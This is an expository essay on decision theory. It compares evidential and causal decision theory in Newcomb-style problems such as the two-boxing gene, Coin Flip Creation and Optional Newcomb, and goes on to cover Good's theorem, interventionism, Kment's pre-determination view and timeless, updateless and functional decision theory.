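Arbital describes a more ambitious way to use the news when both boxes are transparent. You resolve to one-box only if the stock market closes higher that day. If you then see the million, the predictor must have foreseen that you would one-box, and therefore that the market would rise, so you can buy options before it does. This trick needs a predictor that foresees everything your choice depends on. A DNA test contains no information about the stock market, so if you let the market decide, your choice would no longer be related to your genes.

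### The price of not knowing

Although the test makes nobody poorer, an evidentialist might pay to avoid it. Suppose the test is free and never wrong, and half of the people who take it are carriers. If you take it, you will two-box whatever the result, so under EDT this plan is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. Refusing the test and one-boxing is worth $900,000 under EDT, so someone who chose between the plans by EDT would pay up to $399,000 to avoid the test. A causalist two-boxes with or without the test and values both options at $501,000, so they would pay nothing to take or avoid it.

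The $399,000 figure applies if you have not yet settled what you would do without the test. If you are already sure you would one-box, that certainty is evidence that you are not a carrier, and your credence that you are one is 0.1. Choosing to take the test leaves it at 0.1, provided that choice is not itself evidence of your status. Testing is then worth 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, which is $1,000 more than refusing. An evidentialist would therefore take the test, expect to learn that they are not a carrier, and plan to take both boxes afterwards.

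An evidentialist who knows how they would choose will therefore pay to avoid an exact test only if taking it is itself bad news. If t is P(carrier | take the test), and refusing the test and one-boxing is still worth $900,000, they would pay at most (t − 0.1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 to avoid it.

| P(carrier \| take the test) | Value of testing under EDT | What EDT would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $901,000 | Up to $1,000 to take the test |
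| 0.5 | $501,000 | Up to $399,000 to avoid it |
| 0.9 | $101,000 | Up to $799,000 to avoid it |

For someone sure they would one-box, the lower two rows would require carriers to be more willing than non-carriers to take the test. A gene that affects choices about boxes might also affect curiosity about genes, but the original story doesn't imply this.

The link arises automatically when the predictor foresees your whole course of action. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether you will pay and how many boxes you will take. If you follow EDT and don't pay, you will take both boxes whatever you see, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.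 If you pay, you will one-box and probably find the million. EDT therefore recommends paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein note that you would rather commit your later self to one-boxing than pay the dollar. An evidentialist who could make a binding commitment would have no reason to avoid the information, because it would no longer change their choice.

Commitments raise a separate difficulty for EDT, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a case called Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a clinical trial drink one of two sodas. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000, and the other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla. The subjects then choose an ice cream, and vanilla pays $1,000. The payoffs match the running example, and 90% of people choose the flavour their soda makes them desire. Yudkowsky argued that an evidentialist would rather commit to vanilla before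 drinking, because a commitment made then is no evidence of which soda they will get. After drinking, the same person would prefer chocolate, although nobody has told them anything about their soda.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* replies that the answer depends on what earlier subjects did. If they had all made binding commitments and the 90% link still held, committing to vanilla would be bad news too, and EDT would recommend chocolate throughout. If you are the only one who can commit, their record is no evidence about your soda, and committing to vanilla is right, but you face a different problem. The first case is hard to explain, because nobody's commitment could depend on a soda they had not yet drunk. A gene is present before any commitment and could influence it, so an evidentialist has more reason to treat a commitment as a sign of the gene than of the soda.

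### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, explain the proof with a bet that pays $1 if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose you think the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and you would put the horse's chance at 70% after a favourable tip and 30% after an unfavourable one. If you listen first, you will bet only after a favourable tip, so your expected gain is 0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1), or 20 cents.

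The general proof has the same form. Given any answer you might receive, the act you would choose after hearing it is at least as good as the act you would have chosen without hearing it. So the average value of the informed choice, weighted by the probability of each answer, is at least as high as that of the uninformed choice. Good assumed that making the observation does not affect anything on which the success of your acts depends. He also used a form of decision theory in which your credences in the states are the same whichever act you are evaluating.

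EDT does without that last assumption. The proof needs an act's present value to equal the average of its values after each possible answer. In the running example, with an exact test and a credence of 0.5 that you are a carrier, this holds for CDT and fails for EDT:

| | Value before the test | Value if a carrier | Value if not a carrier | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing under EDT | $900,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
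| Two-boxing under EDT | $101,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| One-boxing under CDT | $500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxing under CDT | $501,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls this requirement Desire Reflection and argues that standard EDT violates it while standard CDT does not. The idea behind it is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Someone who one-boxes without knowing their genes can foresee that any accurate genetic report would make them wish they had taken both boxes.

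An evidentialist could reply that Good's theorem is less obvious than it looks. Ahmed and Salow offer two counterexamples, neither of which involves a predictor. The first is an unmarked clock with a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you the hand's position to within one. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, looking tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand were at an even position, you would buy the bet on odd and lose. You know beforehand that looking will lead you to buy the losing bet, so you should not look.

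Ahmed and Salow argue that you couldn't work out the hand's position from your evidence, because you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that a glance had left only 52, 53 and 54 open, you could infer that the hand was at 53, but nobody can read an unmarked clock that precisely. They grant that this account of perception is controversial, but say that a genuine platitude should not depend on rejecting it.

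Their second counterexample uses preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. These preferences conflict with standard expected utility theory because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. If someone learned that the winning ticket was numbered 11 or lower, the two choices would become identical. In at least one of them, the person would then be willing to take the option they now reject, so they have reason not to find out.

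In place of Good's theorem, Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle called Conditionality, on which you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can freely do so. You don't have to learn the answer yourself. For example, a computer could read your DNA and take one box or two according to your instructions. An evidentialist can accept this offer because they can tell the computer to one-box whatever the result, which is the plan they already prefer. They may still refuse to learn the result before choosing, because they know they would two-box if they learned it.

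The two counterexamples support EDT less than this suggests. The DNA test gives an exact answer that you know you have received, so the clock example doesn't justify refusing it. An evidentialist with the running example's payoffs also lacks the kind of risk aversion that might justify the Allais preferences. Ahmed and Salow show that the theorem can fail for other reasons, which leaves open whether EDT's reason for violating it is good.

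### When causalists refuse free information

CDT can also recommend turning down free information. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state that it does not tend to cause. When such an act would influence your later choices, CDT may recommend against using CDT to make those choices. If you know you will follow CDT later, CDT may even recommend one-boxing.

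Adding an offer to the running example produces this result. After you choose, but before anyone opens the opaque box, a dealer will offer you $200,000 for whatever is in it. If you two-box, your credence in the million will have fallen to 0.1, so the contents will seem worth $100,000 and you will sell. If you one-box, your credence will be 0.9 and you will refuse. For a causalist who foresees this, and whose credence in the million is still 0.5, one-boxing and keeping the contents is worth $500,000, while two-boxing and selling them is worth $201,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Two-boxing and keeping the contents would be worth $501,000, but the causalist knows they would sell after two-boxing.

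Free information can lead to the same trouble. Suppose you own the opaque box and the dealer makes the same offer of $200,000. Before deciding whether to sell, you can take a genetic test that is right only 55% of the time, and 90% of the people who choose to take it are carriers. Your credence that the box contains the million will be about 8% after a positive result and 12% after a negative one, so you will sell either way. Before you take the test, your credence is 0.5, so the contents seem worth $500,000. CDT therefore advises against the test, because taking it would lead you to sell them for $200,000.

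If the test were exact, CDT would recommend the opposite. A carrier would sell and a non-carrier would keep the million, so testing would be worth 0.5 × $200,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $600,000. Knowing your status exactly leads you to the right decision about the sale, however strongly taking the test is associated with being a carrier.

Maher proved that CDT never recommends against free observation if you can control your future choices. A causalist who could resolve now to keep the box unless the evidence, judged by their present credences, justified selling it would have no reason to avoid the rough test. The evidentialist in Optional Newcomb is in much the same position, and would also rather make a commitment than pay to remain ignorant.

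The theories still differ in when they turn down information. CDT does so only when gathering the information is evidence of something that matters, while EDT can do so even when it isn't. In Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, looking at the light is no evidence of how the coin landed, yet someone who follows EDT gives up $2,000 to avoid looking.

Causalists can avoid forbidding you to look by replacing CDT's original ranking with a requirement that decisions be ratifiable. Suppose you have decided to take the rough test. Your credence in the million is then 0.1, so selling the contents for $200,000 looks better than keeping them, since they are worth $100,000 on average. The decision to take the test is therefore ratifiable. The same reasoning works whenever your later choices are not themselves signs of the state. Once you suppose that you will look, Good's proof applies to the credences you would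 then have, and the informed choice is at least as good as the uninformed one.

However, you can sometimes meet the requirement without looking. If taking the rough test is a sign of the gene, refusing it may be a sign that you lack it. After deciding to refuse, you might think the contents were worth $900,000 and be glad not to be tempted to sell them. Taking the test and refusing it are then both ratifiable. In some other problems no decision is ratifiable, so a rule that permits only ratifiable decisions would permit none.

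### Is EDT a theory for ostriches?

Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, and added that it "commends the ostrich as rational". The accusation seems to fit an evidentialist who pays not to hear about their genes, but this evidentialist cares only about money, whereas an ostrich wants to avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. The evidentialist would happily hear the result after choosing, but objects to hearing it beforehand because it would change their choice.

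EDT does not recommend avoiding bad news in general, either. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes a patient awaiting lung biopsy results who considers giving the hospital a false address. People with cancer are just as likely to do this as people without it, so a missing letter would be no evidence about whether the patient has cancer. The plan therefore has no benefit according to EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed argued in 2021 that a theory is ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT does not recommend taking the pill.

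Isaacs and Levinstein agree that one-boxing is weak evidence for Lewis's charge, since other decision theories recommend it for reasons unrelated to good news. They think Optional Newcomb is not decisive either, because paying the dollar stops your later self from making a choice that you now consider worse. They therefore constructed a case in which ignorance does not affect any later choice that matters.

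In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner called John if it lands tails, but free him if it lands heads. First they put him through two rounds. In each round, a light flashes red with 90% probability and green with 10% if the coin landed tails, and the reverse if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

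Imagine 200 prisoners in John's position, 100 of whom face torture. We can count how many red flashes they see over the two rounds:

| | Red flashes seen by those who face torture | Red flashes seen by those who will go free | Share seen by those who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone pays on seeing red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

John's credence that he will be tortured is therefore about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. In both rows, 100 of the 200 prisoners face torture. Paying only produces extra red flashes, many of them meaningless, which makes each flash slightly weaker evidence of torture. CDT therefore recommends keeping the dollar.

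The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers think that when he sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. Of the 118 prisoners who do, 99 face torture. John's credence that he faces torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he pays, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this view by adding a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim, so that no prisoner has the same experience twice. The figures of 0.867 and 0.9 then hold on every major view of how he should reason.

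They compare John to someone with migraines who uses a company that predicts them accurately. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. The fee would not prevent any migraines, so even EDT would not recommend paying it today. But once a warning has arrived, learning that you had paid the fee would be good news. Because of John's memory loss and his certainty that he always decides the same way, his paying now is evidence that he paid before.

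An evidentialist could appeal to the ratifiability requirement, which Isaacs and Levinstein accept would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject it because it sometimes forbids every option. They argue that the tickle defence does not help either, because no prior feeling makes it irrelevant whether John actually pays.

"Why ain'cha rich?" also counts against EDT here, since people who pay have less money and are tortured just as often as people who don't. In the two-boxing gene case, by contrast, one-boxers leave with more money on average, and the dispute is over whether to credit their choice for this. John's payment isn't associated with a better outcome even on average. His case is therefore strong evidence that EDT sometimes recommends paying for news alone, but an evidentialist could concede this and still defend one-boxing.

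## If the property settles your choice, is there anything left to decide?

The two-boxing gene doesn't fully settle anyone's choice, since one carrier in ten takes only the opaque box and one non-carrier in ten takes both. *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein, 2017) describes a case where the property does settle it, the Coin Flip Creation problem. Omega, a being that never errs or lies, tells you that it tossed a coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would one-box in this problem, and it put the million in the opaque box. If the coin landed tails, Omega made you someone who would two-box, and it left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you EDT or CDT, or added a single rule to an otherwise ordinary mind.

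The result of the toss is the hidden property, and people whose coin landed tails are the carriers. Treutlein wanted to remove an ambiguity from Oesterheld's story, which doesn't explain how the gene comes to go with two-boxing. Here the cause acts directly on how you decide. If Omega made 1,000 people and half the tosses landed heads, the results would be these:

| | One-boxed | Two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
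| Heads (million in the opaque box) | 500 people, $1,000,000 each | Nobody |
| Tails (opaque box empty) | Nobody | 500 people, $1,000 each |

EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. If your credence in heads is 0.5, CDT values them at $500,000 and $501,000, as in the running example. Treutlein thinks EDT is right, because if you one-box you can be certain that the coin landed heads and that the million is yours. He adds that a weaker link would support the same choice if it were strong enough.

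The empty cells make "Why ain'cha rich?" harder for causalists to answer. In the running example, they could point out that two-boxers won $1,000 more than one-boxers among both carriers and non-carriers. Here each group contains only one kind of chooser, so causalists have to say that a heads person would have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, although Omega makes sure that no heads person does. Treutlein made a similar complaint in reply to a reader, saying that CDT considers what would happen if you two-boxed with the million there, which can't happen, whereas EDT compares only histories that could. He thought this was probably a weak point, and granted that every decision theory has to entertain some impossible hypotheses.

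### "But I don't have a choice"

Many people object that Omega has already made the decision for them. Treutlein replies that everybody is in this position. If physics determines what people do, something settled your choice before you were born, with or without a coin, and the same is true in the standard Newcomb's problem. Knowing that your choice is settled doesn't tell you what to choose. Even an agent that knew its own source code completely would have to treat its decision as uncertain while it deliberated. According to Treutlein, you can assume that you have a choice until you make it, and then you "find out" what you were always going to do.

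This is a good answer to someone who thinks that determinism alone rules out choice. But a critic objected in a 2022 rebuttal that Coin Flip Creation isn't a proper decision problem. In the standard Newcomb's problem, we can ask which way of making decisions we would like to have. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin has already determined how we decide, so the critic thought there was no right or wrong choice. A commenter added that ordinary agents respond to reasons even if physics determines everything they do, so they may act differently if you give them a better argument, whereas Omega's creatures take the same boxes whatever anyone tells them.

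That is a real difference if Omega has added a rule that overrides everything else in your mind. It is less clear if Omega works through your reasoning, for example by making people who got tails find the argument for two-boxing convincing. They would still weigh the arguments and act on their conclusions, but the coin would determine which arguments persuaded them. Treutlein concedes that an outside observer would see only Omega forcing your choice, but he maintains that, from your own perspective, your act is still evidence you can use.

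### Three teachers

One reply to *Did EDT get it right all along?* tests this claim by separating what people learn from what Omega made them do. In its example, three teachers raise orphans. One teaches CDT, one EDT, and one logical decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a reasoning procedure. Omega tosses its coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each teacher one heads child and one tails child.

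Both of the CDT teacher's pupils try to take both boxes. The tails child succeeds and gets $1,000, but the heads child somehow ends up taking one box and gets the million. Both of the EDT teacher's pupils try to take one box. The heads child succeeds, and the tails child ends up with both boxes and $1,000. The third teacher's pupils split the same way. Each teacher's pupils therefore average $500,500, and the commenter concludes that EDT deserves no credit for the heads children's million.

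Treutlein answers that the story has changed the problem. If the teachers can really change how the children decide, the link between coin and choice disappears. If they can't, Omega doesn't have to leave any child struggling against their own hands. It could make the tails children unable to believe EDT. They would then listen to the evidentialist teacher, disagree, and happily take both boxes. He jokes that a reader who is still unconvinced may be living in the tails world. He also compares the teachers to a decision theory course that you take after a predictor has examined you. You would feel just as free after the course, and a good predictor would have taken it into account.

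Under this reply, no child wants one thing and does another, but the averages stay the same. The evidentialist teacher still has one rich pupil and one poor one, though the poor one has now rejected the lesson. The children who end up as evidentialists are all rich, but what the children were taught made no difference to their wealth.

Another of Treutlein's concessions supports the same conclusion. Suppose the coin is a quantum device that produces both results in separate worlds, and you care equally about the people Omega makes in each. EDT is then indifferent between the two acts, because half of these people will be rich whatever you do. Your choice only indicates which half you belong to. Vladimir Nesov accepted something close to this in the replies. On his reading, Omega would never place an agent that one-boxes in a tails world, so the agent's choice determines which world it inhabits.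 An agent that cared only about its own winnings would want the world with the million.

### What would a policy-maker teach?

Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one decision theory does better than another without defining "better," and proposes a measure much like the three teachers. An imagined policy-maker, who could give everyone the same decision theory, perhaps through education, compares the average winnings each theory would produce.

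Let A be 1 if a person two-boxes and 0 if they one-box. Let Y be 1 if the predictor expects them to two-box and 0 if it doesn't. If x is the small prize and z the large one, then

winnings = x × A + z × (1 − Y)

If everyone adopts CDT, A is 1 for everyone. If everyone adopts EDT and the predictor is accurate enough, A is 0. Let Δ be the difference between the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone has CDT and the same probability when everyone has EDT. Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains x from the transparent box and loses Δ × z from the opaque box. CDT therefore does better whenever

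Δ < x / z

With Newcomb's prizes, x / z is 0.001. EDT applies the same threshold to the difference between P(carrier | two-box) and P(carrier | one-box), which measures a correlation rather than the effect measured by Δ. In the running example, that difference is 0.8, but Δ is zero because teaching people decision theory doesn't alter their DNA, so following CDT earns $1,000 more. A predictor that used eye movements, body language or brain activity might detect which theory someone had adopted, and Δ could then be large enough for following EDT to earn more.

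Applied to the coin, the measure gives three results, depending on what the teaching can change:

| What teaching changes | Average with CDT | Average with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the choice nor the contents of the opaque box | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Only the choice | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Both the choice and the contents | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The commenter's story matches the first row. The second row applies if a good teacher can undo Omega's work. The third applies only if teaching can affect a coin toss that happened before the child existed.

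Randomising doesn't help against a DNA test either. Sjölander shows that a theory under which people two-box with some fixed probability can beat both EDT and CDT, but only if the predictor's expectations respond to that probability. Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, under which each agent should maximise their own winnings rather than the population's average, also recommends two-boxing. For a single person whose model of their own case is correct, the causal and evidential calculations coincide, since a carrier who one-boxes gets nothing whether they chose to or an experimenter made them.

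An evidentialist can object to the measure because it rates theories by what would happen if someone imposed them from outside, which is a causal question. Treutlein can add that in his problem nobody can impose a theory. The measure makes the disagreement more precise, but it isn't a neutral way to settle it.

### Is a choice an intervention?

The policy-maker intervenes on people's theories by setting them from outside the causal diagram. Perhaps you intervene on your own act the same way whenever you make a real choice.

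Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used this idea to reinterpret the dispute. They distinguish between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action, or intervention, that brings the event about. Two-boxing is evidence of the gene because the gene usually helps to cause it. An intervention that makes you two-box has no such cause. By the causal Markov condition, a standard axiom of causal modelling, it is therefore independent of everything it doesn't affect, including whether you carry the gene. In the running example, P(carrier | intervene to two-box) and P(carrier | intervene to one-box) are both 0.5. With these figures, EDT's formula favours two-boxing, by $501,000 to $500,000.

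Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, explains that the two camps could both accept that you should maximise expected utility conditional on your decision. They could still disagree about how many boxes to take, because they disagree about whether deciding is an intervention.

But you have no reason to think you are intervening, because the predictor has a good record with people like you and couldn't have predicted an intervention. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern suggests that two-boxers could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should decide as if you were intervening, even if you are almost sure you aren't. The view also implies that someone who is certain that Omega's coin caused their act has nothing to decide, and that no theory can advise them.

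As Gallow objects, whether anything is left to decide matters only to evidentialists, since causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes either way. In Coin Flip Creation, for example, everyone accepts that the coin causes the choice, but evidentialists and causalists still give opposite advice.

Another question is whether agents control interventions. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations sometimes determine which boxes you take. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense because they break the link between your choice and its usual causes. But you don't control them, and they don't respond to what you believe or want. So it would be strange to decide whether to two-box by calculating what to expect if a fluctuation made you do it.

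Stern found two further gaps in Meek and Glymour's argument. The first is that the Markov condition applies to objective chances, which can differ from your credences. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while another gives 40% for each. You think they are equally likely to be right. Neither event affects the other, and both forecasters treat them as independent. If you then see rain in New Orleans, your credence in the first forecaster should still rise to two thirds, and your credence in bad air should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. In the same way, if you were unsure both how likely you were to two-box and how common the gene was, even a free choice could be evidence about your genes.

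Stern closes this gap by requiring that you know the chance of each choice you might make. You then can't learn from your act which hypothesis about the chances is correct.

The second gap appears when you know something about the future. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which either smoking or a more dangerous genetic condition could cause. Given this prediction, smoking would be good news because it would offer the less dangerous explanation. But it wouldn't change the baby's genes, so CDT advises against it if she dislikes smoking at all. To get the same advice from EDT, Stern considers a stronger requirement, that a choice is genuine only if every option has an equal chance.

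Carriers of the two-boxing gene take both boxes 90% of the time, so under this requirement they aren't making genuine choices. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern accepts that upbringing, genes and personality often incline people towards one option, and that readers may find some or all of the requirements too demanding. Stern adds that anyone who rejects them has the beginnings of a new argument against CDT's advice.

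### When the past rules out one of your options

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the settled choice a different role. Kment starts from a bet of Ahmed's about whether to raise your arm. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and the payoffs are these:

| | The past settled that you would keep your arm down | The past did not settle this |
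|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in each column, and you can't affect the past, so standard CDT recommends raising it. But if you raise your arm, the past can't have settled that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

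Kment's explanation is that a rational agent holds fixed whatever their decision can't affect, and asks which option is best given those facts. If the facts rule an option out, there is no possible way for things to go in which you take that option and the facts stay the same. You should therefore assess each option on the assumption that the facts outside your influence allow it. If you are sure that those facts settle your act, they allow one-boxing only if you are going to one-box, so the assumption carries all the evidence that EDT uses. If you are sure that they leave both acts open, the assumption tells you nothing about your status, and you should follow CDT. If you are unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average:

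value(act) = w × V(act) + (1 − w) × U(act)

Here V and U are the act's values under EDT and CDT, and w is your credence that the facts settle what you do, given that they allow this act.

In Coin Flip Creation, Kment's theory recommends one-boxing. It often does so in the running example too, because it is enough for the gene and the rest of the past to settle the choice together, as a determinist thinks they do. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in determinism. We can picture 1,000 people, with the past settling the choice for 500 and leaving it open for the other 500. One-boxing is compatible with the past for 250 of the first group and all of the second, so w is 250/750, or one third. If the usual frequencies hold in both groups, one-boxing is worth about $633,000 and two-boxing about $368,000. One-boxing is worth more unless your credence in determinism is below about 0.25%.

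A theory meant to respect both sides therefore tells nearly everyone to take one box, as EDT does. It also shares some of EDT's trouble with smoking. With the textbook's values and half the population smoking, it would advise against a harmless cigarette if your credence in determinism were above about 29%, unless introspection had already removed the evidence your choice would provide.

Kment considers the objection that the theory makes too much of a tiny difference. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time, and you are sure that the past gives you a 99.99% chance of doing whatever you will do. Both acts remain possible, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you become sure that the chance is 100%, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this sudden change is unsurprising, because the assumption that the past allows an act suddenly becomes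 much more informative. This explains the change, but it is still hard to believe that a difference of 0.01 percentage points should decide what you do.

James Joyce, a defender of CDT, suggests that if the past settles your act, you aren't really facing a choice, so you should deliberate as if it doesn't. Kment answers that the past might settle your act by settling that you make a genuine decision. Kment also imagines that you must bet on or against determinism, which you are nearly certain is true. If you bet on it, you win $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If you bet against it, you lose $1,000,000 if it is true and win $1 if it is false. Someone who ignored the possibility that the past settles their choice would bet against determinism to win a dollar. Stern's two-boxer seems to face the same problem, because he sets aside every possibility in which the choice isn't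 an intervention.

### Could one-boxing cause the million?

Everyone so far has assumed that your choice can't affect how the coin landed. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, ask what entitles causalists to this assumption. They adapt a 1954 example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. You find that an envelope never contains a bill if you say "Click!" before opening it. This goes on for months, and you can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!". Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!". This turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because staying silent saves you tuppence whether or not there is a bill inside.

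A causalist will say that the word "Click!" can't affect what somebody posted yesterday. If the reason is that causes never come after their effects, Price and Liu ask why rational action should respect that rule in such an unusual case. The causalist could instead define a cause as something it is rational to do for the sake of its effect. But then we have to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before we can know what it causes, and CDT can't help us decide, because it judges an act by what the act causes.

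Price and Liu favour this second view, on which the rational use of a link makes it causal. If it is rational to one-box to get the million, then one-boxing causes the million to be there, and CDT agrees with EDT. They don't extend this to every correlation. Even on their view of causation, giving up smoking to avoid cancer is ineffective, because people who quit for this reason have the gene as often as smokers do. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, similarly recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in more realistic ones.

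The test is whether people who act for the sake of the evidence do better over a long series of cases. They don't if the property is an ordinary gene that has no influence on whether people care about such evidence, so Price and Liu should take both boxes in that case. In Coin Flip Creation, everyone who one-boxes gets the million, whatever their reasons, so by this test one-boxing would seem to cause a coin to have landed heads before the one-boxer existed. But the case of the three teachers shows that "people who act for the sake of the evidence" is ambiguous. It could mean the children who carry out the policy, who all get rich, or the children who learn it, who do no better than anyone else. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about which group matters, so they will also disagree about whether one-boxing passes the test.

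## Does it matter whether the predictor reads your genes or your reasoning?

Price and Liu take one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem, but not when the predictor reads an ordinary gene. Yudkowsky divides the cases similarly, but for a different reason. His test is whether the prediction depends on the conclusion your reasoning reaches. He was partly answering Nozick, who had asked one-boxers what difference could justify ignoring dominance in Newcomb's problem but following it in the cases of inherited disease.

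### One calculation in two places

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't worked out the answer. A reliable source tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. For each screen, your credence in each number should be about 0.5. Yet you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186 and the Neptunian screen shows 669,168, because you are sure the screens will agree.

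This is odd by Reichenbach's standard. The factory that built both calculators is their common cause, and you know exactly what state it left them in. That knowledge should make the two displays independent, as it would if the machines rolled dice. They remain correlated because you don't know the answer to the calculation, even though you know the state of both machines. Yudkowsky therefore adds the result of the calculation to the causal diagram as a separate variable. It represents your uncertainty about a result that both machines will display, not a physical effect of numbers on machines.

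He treats decisions in the same way. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. a predictor copies him and has the copy choose between taking one box and taking both. The predictor fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. Andy faces the same choice, with the same information and surroundings. His reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the copy's, so he leaves with $1,000,000 if he one-boxes and $1,000 if he two-boxes. Under timeless decision theory, an agent compares the possible conclusions of its reasoning by what follows from each one everywhere that reasoning takes place, so Andy takes one box.

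A causalist will object that the copy finished an hour ago, so Andy's choice can't affect it. Yudkowsky replies that CDT requires Andy to imagine one-boxing after a copy with the same procedure has two-boxed, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has different answers in Mongolia and on Neptune. He admits that a timeless agent also imagines impossible things, since its procedure will reach only one conclusion. But the timeless agent doesn't yet know which conclusions are impossible, whereas the causalist can see the inconsistency while imagining it.

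The predictor doesn't have to copy Andy neuron by neuron. It might find a short cut to his conclusion, as Carl Friedrich Gauss did when, as a schoolboy, he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the short cut is equally accurate whatever Andy concludes, the expected values are the same as EDT's, so the threshold is again 50.05%.

Two related theories have an agent choose a policy instead of a single act. The computer engineer Wei Dai described what became updateless decision theory in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent looks for what *Updateless Decision Theory* calls "the best mapping from observations to actions", and judges it by the probabilities from before any observations. When both boxes are transparent, such an agent leaves the $1,000 even if it can see the million.

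Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, present it as CDT with two changes. You choose the rule you decide by, and you count whatever follows logically from that rule among its effects. If E(U | ...) is expected utility and do(...) means that an intervention sets a variable, the theories maximise these quantities:

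EDT: E(U | act, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(act), observations)

Functional decision theory: E(U | do(rule))

### Why the timeless theory chews the gum

Nobody copies or predicts anyone in the chewing gum case. Yudkowsky asks how chewing could remain a sign of the CGTA gene once people had read the research. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew, and chewing would no longer indicate who has the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without CGTA follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with CGTA use another procedure, which tells them to chew. Louie knows this and has to decide whether to chew.

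In Louie's diagram, CGTA affects which procedure a person uses but not what the procedure concludes. Similarly, a factory fault could change which program a calculator runs without changing the product of 678 and 987. The procedure's conclusion also doesn't affect who has the gene. If Louie's procedure concluded that people should avoid gum, everyone using it would do so, just as many of them would have CGTA, and more of them would die.

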